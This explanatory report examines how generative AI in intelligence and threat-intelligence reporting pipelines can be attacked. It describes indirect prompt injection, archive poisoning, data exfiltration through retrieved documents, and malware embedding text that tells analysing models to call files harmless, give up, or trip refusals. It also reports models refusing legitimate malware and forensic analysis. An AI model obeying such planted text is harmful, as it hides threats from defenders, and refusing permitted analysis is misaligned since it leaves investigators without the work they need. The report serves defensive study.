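# Security risks of generative AI in intelligence reporting pipelines

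## How intelligence reports are produced and where language models now work

An intelligence reporting pipeline is the chain of people and software that turns collected material, such as intercepted messages, satellite images or the logs of a hacked computer, into a released report that someone can act on. Since 2023, government agencies and corporate security teams have been adding generative AI to that chain, much of it language models, which take in text and produce text. The models sort incoming material, translate and summarise it, draft reports and, in some products, email the results. The main security problem is that adversaries wrote much of what the models read, because intelligence is about adversaries, and they can tailor what they write to the models.

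Spy agencies publish little about how their systems work, so the detailed public evidence comes mostly from cyber threat intelligence (CTI) and security operations centres (SOCs). CTI is reporting by governments, companies and researchers on hackers and their tools, targets and methods. SOCs are the teams that watch an organisation's logs and alerts for intrusions. Applying this evidence to a state agency is an inference, probably a fair one where the software is the same, but a weaker one where the agency relies mostly on closed networks and its own review rules for protection.

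### From a question to a finished report

*AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to gather and interpret information they cannot get themselves. A president, for example, cannot sit in on another government's cabinet meeting. The CIA's public explainer, *The intelligence cycle*, divides the work into five stages: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination.

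The process starts with a request, usually from the president, the National Security Council or the head of a federal agency, according to Government Executive's *Producing Intelligence* (2003). Agencies then collect information from intercepted communications, informants, covert operatives, newspapers and broadcasts. Next, staff process this material so that analysts can read it. The US government's guide *How the IC Works* explains that they decode messages, translate broadcasts, prepare files for storage and search, and format reports from human sources and put them in context so they are easier to follow. The analyst who writes the report may never see the original, so a mistranslation or a dropped paragraph during processing can reach the reader.

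Analysts weigh the processed material, add context and combine it into finished intelligence, meaning an assessed report for a decision-maker. Some reports rest on a single kind of collection, while "all-source" reports draw on everything available. According to *What is Intelligence?* by ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, one agency may write alone or coordinate the text with others, and the result goes to the president, cabinet departments, military commanders and Congress as papers, briefings, maps or video. Before release, supervisors and editors check the draft against written standards of analysis.

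Those standards still apply after a report is released. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised on the ground that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations (CIA, 2026). A presidential advisory board had selected them from hundreds of reports from the previous decade. Whether or not the selection was sound, a finished report evidently stays on record under the agency's name for years, and so does any false statement in it until somebody finds it.

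The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the cycle dates from a time when information was scarce and readers were few, and that agencies should rethink the structure instead of using AI to run the old steps faster. That may well be right for managing intelligence work, but the steps are still useful for securing the pipeline because they mark the points where text passes from one person or program to the next.

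A CTI briefing goes through similar steps but involves far fewer people. Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)* describes how an analyst does the job manually, gathering information from threat feeds, tools and portals, filtering and correlating it, and mapping it onto the organisation's own risks before writing. This takes hours or days. The readers are the chief information security officer, security managers and other analysts. They want to know which attackers are active against organisations like theirs and which of their machines have the flaw those attackers are using, a narrower question than a president's.

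Readers also use the two products differently. A finished state report is meant to change what a reader believes about, for example, a foreign government's intentions, and that reader usually has other advisers. A CTI briefing often carries indicators of compromise, which are technical signs of an intrusion such as a domain name or a file fingerprint. A defender can load these straight into blocking software, so an error in the briefing can lead to action within the hour. CTI also relies heavily on feeds and public web pages to which outsiders can contribute, and a company's security team rarely has an equivalent of a second agency that must agree to the text.

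### Language models, retrieval and agents

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. When an analyst uses the model, it draws on what it learned in training and on the text in its context window, which is the text it processes at one time. The window holds the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's question and any documents the software has added. The model cannot read a report that is not in the window.

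An agency's archive is far too big for any model's context window, and the training data does not include yesterday's intercepts. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the stored documents into passages and indexes them, commonly by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it and copies them into the context window, and the model answers from them, often with citations. This keeps answers current and gives readers something to check. It also means that anyone who can get a passage into the store, and get it to rank well for a likely question, can insert text into the model's context window.

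An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and can use tools such as search, databases or email. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, defines AI agents as systems that can create content and also operate autonomously, making decisions as conditions change. An agent works in a loop. The model reads its goal and a list of available tools, then writes a request, such as a database search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. Each result therefore shapes the next step, which makes agents attractive but also means that a hostile search result can do more damage than it could in a plain summary. The experts GAO consulted said more generally that generative AI brings new risks that can expand the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker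 can get at a system.

### Why outside text can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection means placing text in material a model will later read so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise twenty forum posts about a ransomware gang, and one post ends with an instruction to leave a certain server address out of any summary of the thread. A human reader would find that line odd and might well report it as a finding. The model may do the same, or it may leave out the address and give the analyst a fluent summary with nothing visibly wrong.

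This is possible because instructions and outside material reach the model as the same kind of text, in one sequence. Older software had a related problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Engineers dealt with it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never ran the data. A language model has no such separation. Developers mark which text comes from the operator and which from a document, and they train models to give the operator's text more weight. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but the preference is learned, and unusual wording can get past it in a way that it could not get past a fixed rule in code.

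In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published the first description of the attack, *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt, for example to get round the model's content restrictions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves documents, a stranger with no access to the system can attack somebody else's session by planting text where the application will find it. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat service, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. In one case, the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser read a web page for the user, and text hidden from the user on that page steered the model.

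The most worrying finding by Greshake and colleagues for intelligence work is that a model compromised by prompt injection might misreport search results when summarising them, show sources selectively, or even run follow-up searches for evidence that supports the planted claim. An analyst would recognise this as bad analysis, even with citations. The underlying cause has not changed, but the demonstrations were qualitative and used models that have since been replaced, so they establish that the attack exists without showing how often it works today.

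Injection is also different from lying. A forum post that falsely blames an attack on a rival gang contains no instruction, and a model that repeats the claim has done what the analyst asked. Better separation of instructions from data would not stop the model from repeating the claim.

### What the agencies have disclosed

Early uses were mostly in processing. Ewbank (2024) described the CIA using AI for triage, translation and transcription, and highlighted OSIRIS, a tool that helps analysts sort open-source material. By June 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with satellite and aerial imagery, was circulating products that no person had touched. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described their label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Software fills in a matrix on the label showing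 whether a machine read the image or disseminated the product. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. Fully automated products were reaching senior American readers well before the CIA announced one, but NGA works largely with pictures, so its experience is poor evidence about planted text.

On April 9, 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. It is unclear how much the AI did by itself. A Politico story, reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), calls the result the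 "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was created "without human involvement", but includes no quotation from Ellis to support this. SCSP's own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, uses the milder term "AI-assisted".

It is also unclear what sort of report it was. *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a Legal Tech Monitor column by someone who attended, describes it as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. The column is not a strong source, but if it is right, the report may have been a write-up of collected information rather than finished analysis. Ellis's statement supports the claim that AI generated a report, but not that the CIA has used AI to produce an assessment for the president.

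The plan for AI "coworkers" is better documented. Ellis said the agency will build them into all of its analytic platforms within a couple of years, as a kind of classified generative AI. They will flag trends, help with triage and "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", as quoted by Defense One. Within a decade, officers are to manage teams of AI agents. Ellis insisted that the coworker "won't do the thinking" for analysts, but that is somewhat at odds with having it help draft key judgments, which are the conclusions at the head of an assessment and often the only part a busy reader takes in. An analyst who edits a machine's draft is still thinking, but starts from the machine's answer. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal two months later, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative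 and that analysts may give them too much weight.

Ellis said the agency would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the longer version of the Defense One story, adds that humans would remain part of the process. In June, Ratcliffe said, "Only people can decide which path to follow" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He also promised "smart risks" and new tools for every officer. The statements about human decision-making are general principles. Ratcliffe did not specify whether a person must approve every report before release, and neither did Ellis in the published accounts. It is also unclear whether triage counts as a key decision, although ranking incoming material by software in effect determines what no analyst will ever read.

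The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, has been somewhat more specific about where humans check model output. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that this output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", as ExecutiveGov reported. But the check he described is a legal one. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* also describes the final human approval as a check on whether AI systems comply with laws and regulations. A summary can satisfy every surveillance rule and still repeat a planted falsehood. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief said in September 2026 that tasks which now take days or weeks will go "much faster" with AI.

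Other deployments are known mostly by name. According to SCSP, the US military's Indo-Pacific command can field tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months, and Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024. At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, said he wanted analysts to be free to experiment with AI as long as its unrefined output did not reach policymakers, which would place the barrier between the draft and the reader.

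### An automated briefing, step by step

The only pipelines whose workings are public are commercial ones. Microsoft sells a Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent as part of Security Copilot, its generative-AI assistant for security teams. The agent produces in minutes a cyber threat intelligence (CTI) briefing that takes an analyst hours or days. When Security Copilot was new in early 2023, Greshake and colleagues listed it among the products that vendors were rushing out without adequate safeguards.

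Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent combines Microsoft's own threat intelligence with data on the customer's weaknesses. The threat intelligence consists of profiles and articles on attackers, their tools and their techniques. The data on weaknesses comes from a Microsoft product that tracks vulnerabilities on internal machines and, if the customer has it, another that looks for exposed systems on the internet. *Introducing the Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent* (Browning, 2025) describes matching the two as the agent's purpose. An administrator sets how many vulnerabilities the agent researches and how many days it looks back, and names the region and industry that matter.

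From there, the agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, including which intelligence to include and what to put first. Browning notes that the steps can change from day to day; for instance, once the customer has fixed a flaw, intelligence about that flaw drops in priority. Two runs with identical settings may therefore consult different material, so a reviewer cannot approve the sequence once and assume that later runs will follow it. Microsoft provides an activity map for each run, but it only records steps the agent has already taken.

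At launch in March 2025, customers could have the agent run every 24 hours. According to Microsoft's instructions for the version in Defender, its security portal, the default is now every seven days, and users can also start a run manually. The agent runs under either an existing user's account or, as Microsoft recommends, a separate identity created with only the read permissions it needs. Those permissions cover vulnerability data, the inventory of devices and their configuration, and Advanced Hunting, Microsoft's tool for querying detailed event records. These records can contain text chosen by an intruder, but Microsoft does not specify how much of it, if any, reaches the model.

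If the administrator forgets to give the agent access to the right groups of devices, the section on the organisation's exposure may appear as "not available" or return zero results. Zero results are worse, because a hurried reader could conclude that the organisation isn't exposed. This can happen without an attacker, but a successful attack could look the same in the report.

The finished briefing has a summary for executives and a technical section with recommended fixes and links to the vulnerable machines. The agent emails it to the user or distribution group the administrator entered at setup, and Browning advertises delivery straight to the security chief's inbox. Microsoft's setup steps don't include having a person approve the text before it is sent. Analysts can later open the saved report, inspect the activity map and click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the security chief may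 already have read it and given orders. A customer who wants McCool's barrier can probably get it with little effort by entering an analyst's address as the recipient and having the analyst forward the report.

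## Mapping what an attacker can write into the pipeline

Securing a reporting pipeline starts with listing every input and recording who can write to it, which model reads it, what that model may do next, and who relies on the result. Most teams already have a list of data sources, but it usually names who delivers each item, and for this purpose who wrote it matters more. A company's web server writes its own logs, but visitors supply some of the text in them, such as the URLs they request and the usernames they try. An email from a trusted partner may quote a ransom note, and a careful news article about a hacking group may reproduce the group's statement word for word.

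The record of which model reads what has to include informal use. In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England sent a local safety committee a written report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that the chief constable denied that AI was used to prepare the document, while another interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable later admitted this to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. There was no attacker, and most of the other errors Cooke lists look like ordinary human exaggeration, but the chief constable had wrongly told both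 inspectors and Parliament that no model had contributed to the report. Cooke also found that some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, so nobody had properly validated it.

The harm an attacker can cause depends largely on what the model is allowed to do. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) studies investigators who use models to examine seized computers. This setting is close to intelligence work because the suspect wrote much of the evidence. The paper argues that the model's role and permissions matter more than the choice of model. A read-only model can at worst draw a wrong conclusion, while one that can write files or reach the network can also act on the investigator's systems. In a reporting pipeline, though, conclusions are the product, so a read-only model is still worth attacking.

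It also helps to record whether a person would see the same text as the model. White letters on a white page are invisible to someone reading a PDF, but software that extracts the text passes them to the model. Breitinger and colleagues call this a perception gap and point out that human review cannot close it if the reviewer looks only at the rendered page.

### The map of an example desk

Suppose a CTI desk with ordinary inputs and outputs takes in 400 items a day: 200 log excerpts, 20 malware samples, 170 reports and web articles, and 10 emails from partner organisations. Each day it sends a 12-item briefing to 40 recipients and issues a machine-readable feed of indicators of compromise.

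The pipeline uses three models. A triage model reads the logs and the text extracted from malware, discards what looks harmless and writes notes on the rest. A research agent handles the reports, articles and emails. A drafting model turns their notes into the briefing and fills the indicator feed. An analyst approves the briefing but does not go through the feed line by line. The recipients' security software loads the feed automatically.

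| Input | Who can write to it | Which model reads it | What that model may do next | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 log excerpts | Anyone who can send traffic to a monitored server | Triage model | Discard the excerpt or write a note | Drafting model, then the 40 recipients |
| 20 malware samples | Whoever built the malware or altered a copy | Triage model | Discard the sample, write a note, propose indicators | Drafting model, recipients, their blocking software |
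| 170 reports and web articles | Anyone who publishes a page the desk collects or contributes to a feed it takes | Research agent | Follow links, search the archive, save passages to it, propose indicators | Drafting model, recipients, their blocking software |
| 10 partner emails | Partner staff, anyone in control of their accounts, authors of quoted or attached text | Research agent | All of the above, and draft a reply | The partner, drafting model, recipients |
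| Archive of past items and briefings | Desk staff and, indirectly, anyone whose text the agent has saved | Research agent and drafting model | Use a passage as background for any later item | Readers of future briefings |

The map should also include the archive, which is not one of the day's 400 items, because a single passage planted there can affect briefings on unrelated subjects months later.

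The daily inputs, from easiest to hardest for an attacker to write to, are logs, reports and web articles, malware samples, and partner emails. An attacker can put text into a log for free with a single web request, which the server records automatically. A web page is nearly as cheap to publish, but the desk has to choose to collect it. Getting a sample to the triage model normally takes working malware that somebody catches, although nearly every sample that arrives has a hostile author. To get text into a partner email, an attacker needs a partner's account or text that a partner will pass on.

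Ranked by consequence, partner emails come first, followed by reports and web articles, then malware samples, then logs. Partner emails contain material shared in confidence, analysts doubt it least, and the agent that reads it can also write to people outside the desk. The same agent reads the reports and articles, and whatever it saves from them stays in the archive. A malware sample can put false indicators into the feed. A misread log excerpt usually hides one event at one organisation, though a SOC that depends on its model to notice intrusions would be right to rank logs first. Reports and web articles come second on both lists, so the desk should probably start there.

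### What an attacker might want

An attacker will often want the briefing to omit something. The desk reduces 400 items to 12, so even if every briefing item drew on five inputs, 340 would leave no trace in the briefing. An intruder could add a line to each web request saying that the security administrator has approved this traffic. If that line leads the triage model to discard the excerpt containing those requests, the omission will be hard to notice among the many excerpts discarded for good reasons. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, got one commercial model to write summaries that omitted or played down an attack, usually without calling it harmless outright.

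Inserting a false event is harder, at least in the briefing, where it has to be selected for one of 12 places and then get past an analyst and 40 readers. The indicator feed is an easier target. A fake vendor report that lists a competitor's payment site as a ransomware server could lead 40 organisations to block it. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) proposes software that extracts hackers' techniques from threat reports, and considers both kinds of tampering. Someone who alters a report can add techniques that the evidence does not support, or reword the real ones so that software fails to recognise them.

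A subtler attack changes who is blamed for an event, or how confident the report sounds, without changing the event itself. Jin and Shin give the example of Olympic Destroyer, malware from 2018 that its makers built to resemble the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Analysts attribute it to the Russian group Sandworm. In an intelligence pipeline, a planted sentence might change "possibly" to "very likely" or present a poor source as reliable. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's survey of attacks on business AI systems, describes a commercial version of this tactic. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The prompts instructed the visitor's assistant to do things like remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

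Malware authors have also tried to stop the analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program containing 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks, apparently meant to make a model stop analyzing the program. If the desk's software counts an abandoned sample as finished, the effect is the same as leaving the sample out. An attacker can also try to discredit the evidence. In one test by Breitinger and colleagues, text on a seized disk led an agent to write a file on the investigator's computer saying that the disk was faulty and its data unreliable. The agent could do this only because the researchers had given it a tool for writing files.

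Wasting analysts' time takes less skill. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026), a practitioner's warning about open-source investigations, describes a false lead that takes up two hours, then a day, until a whole team is collecting on the wrong person or place. An attacker could do this to the desk by publishing a dozen articles about a hacking group that does not exist. The articles would waste analysts' time even if they did not fool anyone for long.

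Finally, an attacker may want to extract restricted material. Intrinsec describes GeminiJack, a weakness that Noma Security found in Google's enterprise AI search. The attacker hides instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. When an employee later runs an ordinary search, the system retrieves the instructions, and the model follows them, looking up confidential data and putting it in the web address of an image. Loading the image sends the data to the attacker. At the desk, a web article could tell the research agent to search the archive for partner emails and add what it finds to a link.

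Even an empty request can reveal to an attacker that someone is investigating. Breitinger and colleagues planted a note on a disk asking the reader to register the review at a web address. The agent contacted the address even though its written reasoning shows that it did not mistake the note for an instruction from the examiner.

### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

The weakest attacker on the map can only send traffic or publish pages. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker with no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter a log after the server has recorded it. The attacker knows that a model will read the logs but has not seen the model's instructions. Such an attacker could write to 370 of the desk's 400 daily items if all 170 reports and articles came from places open to outsiders. Some come from established vendors, so the true number is lower.

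Outsiders may also be able to test an attack before using it. Breitinger and colleagues note that a commercial forensic product ships with the same prompts for every customer, so an adversary can study a copy offline and try different wordings until one works. The copy has to be the same version the target uses, and an attacker who can't identify the product needs text that works on several. Attacks on a state agency that writes its own prompts and keeps them classified are probably harder to test, but that advantage shrinks as the agency adopts widely used commercial tools.

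A compromised partner or supplier gives the attacker a better position. An attacker who controls a partner's mailbox writes with the partner's reputation, and the desk may treat the message as confirmation of something it read on the web. Someone who can edit a shared threat-intelligence database can change a report after its author has finished with it. Software suppliers do not fit into any single row of the table. Intrinsec reports that in March 2026 criminals inserted credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. An attacker in that position could affect all 400 items.

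Insiders can change the archive, the models' standing instructions and the list of recipients. Intrinsec considers them realistic suspects for poisoning a knowledge base. Breitinger and colleagues exclude bribery and other pressure on the examiner from their study because it is not specific to language models. Bribery itself is not, but a model changes what a bribed insider can do. An analyst who shades one assessment is usually named on it. One sentence added to the drafting model's instructions could shade every briefing, and colleagues might blame the model. The map should therefore list everyone who can edit those instructions.

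### How this differs from older deception

Adversaries have long planted false information for intelligence services to read. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, double agents under British control told German intelligence about a large Allied army group in south-east England that mostly did not exist. German officers could read those reports carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the facts in them were false. A model can be misled in the same way. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) discusses this problem for the US military, whose AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

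Prompt injection exploits how a model reads text. In an example from Breitinger and colleagues, a human investigator treats the sentence "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a model might treat it as an instruction and drop the file.

One of their demonstrations combined a false claim with an instruction. The researchers put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk, along with a note saying that the photographs showed triceratops and that the reader should disregard the rhinoceros label. They then asked an agent running a small open model whether the disk held any pictures classified as rhinos, and it answered no. The forensic software gave the agent only text, so it could not look at the photographs, as an examiner could have. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but it was a single run and the agent mentioned the note in its answer, so it does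 not show how often the attack would get past a careful examiner.

Attackers could interfere with the reader before generative AI. A mole inside a service could suppress a report, and forensic investigators have long had to deal with files that crash or take over their software. Breitinger and colleagues class prompt injection as a new form of attack on forensic tools. But suppressing a report required recruiting a person, and taking over software required finding a particular flaw in it. Writing a suitable sentence takes much less effort, and an attacker can put it in thousands of places.

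Lies and instructions also call for different defences. An analyst can deal with a false claim by asking who made it, who benefits and whether an independent source agrees. Dekens would also ask what the source wants the analyst's AI to do. But none of these questions helps if the model removed a contradiction before the analyst saw the summary. A filter that looks for instructions will pass a plain lie, though lies do not always work on models. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. The desk has to plan for both lies and instructions, and it can use the same map for both because anyone who can write an instruction into an input can also write a lie there.

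### What has happened in public

Attempts to manipulate analysis tools are well documented. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware that crudely told models to ignore all previous instructions, which failed against some models and may have been an experiment. Google, reviewing late 2025, had not seen advanced hacking groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products. By June 2026 SentinelLABS had linked Mac malware containing one such attempt, with high confidence, to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The security company ESET found another attempt in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. These cases show that state-aligned hackers have begun to write text meant to manipulate defenders' models. But SentinelLABS studied the contents of a file and did not report that it had fooled a working analysis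 team.

Intrinsec collected 36 public cases involving business AI systems, 20 of them real incidents and 16 research. Four of the real incidents were supply-chain compromises, and two involved instructions in material a model retrieved. Both knowledge-base poisoning cases were research. These counts depend on what companies disclose and what Intrinsec chose to include, so they don't reliably show how often such attacks occur. Reliable attribution is also rare. Many of the incidents began with ordinary methods such as phishing and stolen accounts, then did more damage because an AI system had access to too much.

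There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of planted text corrupting a state agency's finished intelligence. The CIA's retractions of February 2026 do not count, because the agency gave other reasons for them. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because an agency would probably classify the evidence, and if an attacker had kept something out of a report, the report might show no sign of it.

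The closest public incident is a breach of an open-source analysis system that affected the CIA, NGA and ODNI. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the intruders probably used Artex, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer. It also reports that some early signs pointed to China, although investigators did not know who was responsible. The accounts describe exposed data and do not mention altered reports.

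Exposure alone could still help someone who wants to plant text, because an attacker who saw what analysts search for would know which topics to write about so that the system collects the page. A security adviser quoted in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) said that these searches also reveal American priorities and blind spots, and that such systems are difficult to protect because they need a connection to the open internet to collect public material.

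## Malware samples that carry text aimed at the analysing model

A malware author controls every byte of the file, including parts the computer ignores when the program runs. Scripts can contain comments, which the computer skips, and compiled programs can contain sentences they never use, stored among strings such as error messages and web addresses. Analysts have long read this material because it can reveal a server address or the author's language, so an early step in triage is to extract all the readable text from a file. A pipeline with a language model then passes that text, or the whole script, to the model to assess whether the file is dangerous.

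*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes scanners that paste the file into the prompt right after the operator's instructions, so any sentence in the file can serve as an indirect prompt injection. Older tricks against analysis, such as encrypting the code, try to stop anyone from reading the file, but this malware's author wants the model to read it. The risk is greater if the model has tools, and Check Point Research noted that by mid-2025 some analysts had connected models to their reverse-engineering software and let them run commands.

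### Cases from FRUITSHELL to GuardBreaker

The earliest known case is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top telling AI systems not to bother analysing the file because it only generates prime numbers. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, points out that the script contains no code for generating primes. The author may not have been a criminal, as Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, although Google has reported it in real use. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL,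 so the actors had copied only the comment.

In June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. It was a half-finished prototype that printed stolen files to the screen instead of sending them anywhere. The code included an instruction for any model reading it to forget its earlier instructions and reply that it had detected no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The Stack got the requested reply from ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar, but it had given them the sentence directly, so the chatbots were following a user's request rather than mistaking evidence for an instruction. The Stack also reports that the trick consistently failed in production systems with even basic checks.

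Gaslight, the Mac program linked to North Korea, was made with much more care. It was uploaded to VirusTotal on May 22, 2026, and SentinelLABS published an analysis in June. Its 38 fake system messages fill 3.5 kilobytes and copy the formatting that an analysis program might use to separate its own instructions from the file's contents, so a model could mistake them for messages from the software running the analysis. They report expired sessions, full disks, programs shut down for lack of memory and operations that keep failing. When SentinelLABS wrote its analysis, Gaslight was not detected by any of the conventional antivirus engines on VirusTotal that scan files without running them, and Apple's detection rule recognised only that exact file.

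Also in June, the technique appeared in open-source packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files in 19 packages on PyPI, where Python programmers download shared code. This wave, called Hades, was part of a campaign related to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through such packages. The malicious code began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. According to the technical description quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the computer skips the comment and runs the code after it. ESET reports that the security company StepSecurity found a more direct prompt in the same campaign, which told models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

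On August 31, Markovic (2026) reported in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used a script in Ukraine with a planted comment, which ESET calls GuardBreaker. The comment contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon, and the script's code installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the victim was running well-known analysis tools. The comment is consistent with that habit, and ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system.

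The published accounts of Skynet, Gaslight and GuardBreaker identify no security product that returned a wrong verdict because of the embedded text. The text shows intent to interfere, but does not prove that it fooled a product. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so even a sophisticated group may do it without knowing whether it works.

### Claiming innocence, faking a failure, provoking a refusal

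FRUITSHELL and Skynet contain text meant to make the model report that the file is harmless, either by claiming that it is or by telling the model to say so. A model that follows this text produces a complete, confident report, which makes the error hard to notice. However, the claim is easy to test against the code. For example, a file described as a prime-number generator has no reason to open a network connection.

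Gaslight's author wanted the analysis to stop. The fake messages describe problems on the analyst's side, such as an expired session or low disk space, and make no claim about the program itself. A model that treats them as real may give up or submit a shortened report. The remedy is simple because ordinary software can check the session and the disk space. A pipeline should take those facts from the operating system, never from the model.

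GuardBreaker and the Hades comment are meant to make the model refuse to answer. Providers of commercial models commonly add a guardrail, a safety filter that checks the model's input and output and can replace the answer with a refusal. A request for help with a nuclear weapon is likely to trigger it. If the scanner's software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it will let the malware through, so the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model about the file.

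Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested this with one Shai-Hulud file that opened with text resembling classified weapons documents. Claude refused in the chatbot, the programming interface and the coding agent. Gemini refused through the programming interface but identified the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and pointed out both the planted prompt and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis before the guardrail erased it.

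The test used a single file, and the list of models that refused may already be out of date because vendors change their filters often. Still, it demonstrates the technique against current commercial models, which the files alone could not do. It also suggests that a stricter guardrail can make a model worse at analysing malware. According to Cohen, moving the planted text to the end of the file would not help the defender, because the filter evaluates the whole input at once.

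Refusals also happen without planted text. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data during a breach. A state agency probably faces more of these accidental refusals than a company, because it routinely covers foreign weapons programmes. Cisco Talos argues that security teams should set their own guardrails, because filters chosen by an outside provider can slow or halt an investigation. That would be easiest with a locally run model, but a desk that keeps using a commercial one can still decide what its software does after a refusal.

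Attackers can also overload a model without giving it any instruction. ESET describes a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, that repeats one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times. Its author apparently wanted to fill the context window before the model reached the malicious part. A file in an unusual format might have a similar effect if the pipeline reads only some of it.

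### How often it works

The Talos study covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, from four families (groups of related malware): FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), Talos's newsletter from the same day, applies the 35% to the techniques in general. Fetterman applies it only to the best ones, and if that is right, the average technique did worse.

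The newsletter also reports that the methods range from simple comments to "template spraying", which targets particular language models, and that some of the malware would be serious even without them. MANTLEMAZE, for example, abuses flawed drivers to switch off security software from the operating system's kernel.

The 84 samples are not a measure of how common the technique is. Talos collects them with CAIRN, a research tool that *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as searching the text and other data that scanning services have already extracted from files. One of CAIRN's filters looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems, so the collection includes only files whose text that filter recognises.

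If the desk receives one such sample a week and the text is as effective as Talos's best, at 35%, the attacker would get the desired outcome about 18 times a year. The desk might ask the model three times and accept a clean verdict only if all three runs agree. If the runs were independent, the rate would fall to about 4% (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). They probably aren't, since wording that works on a model once is likely to work on it again. In the extreme case, the text would work every time in about a third of the samples and never in the rest, so repeating the question wouldn't help. A second model from another developer is a better check, and ESET recommends using several models alongside other methods and human expertise.

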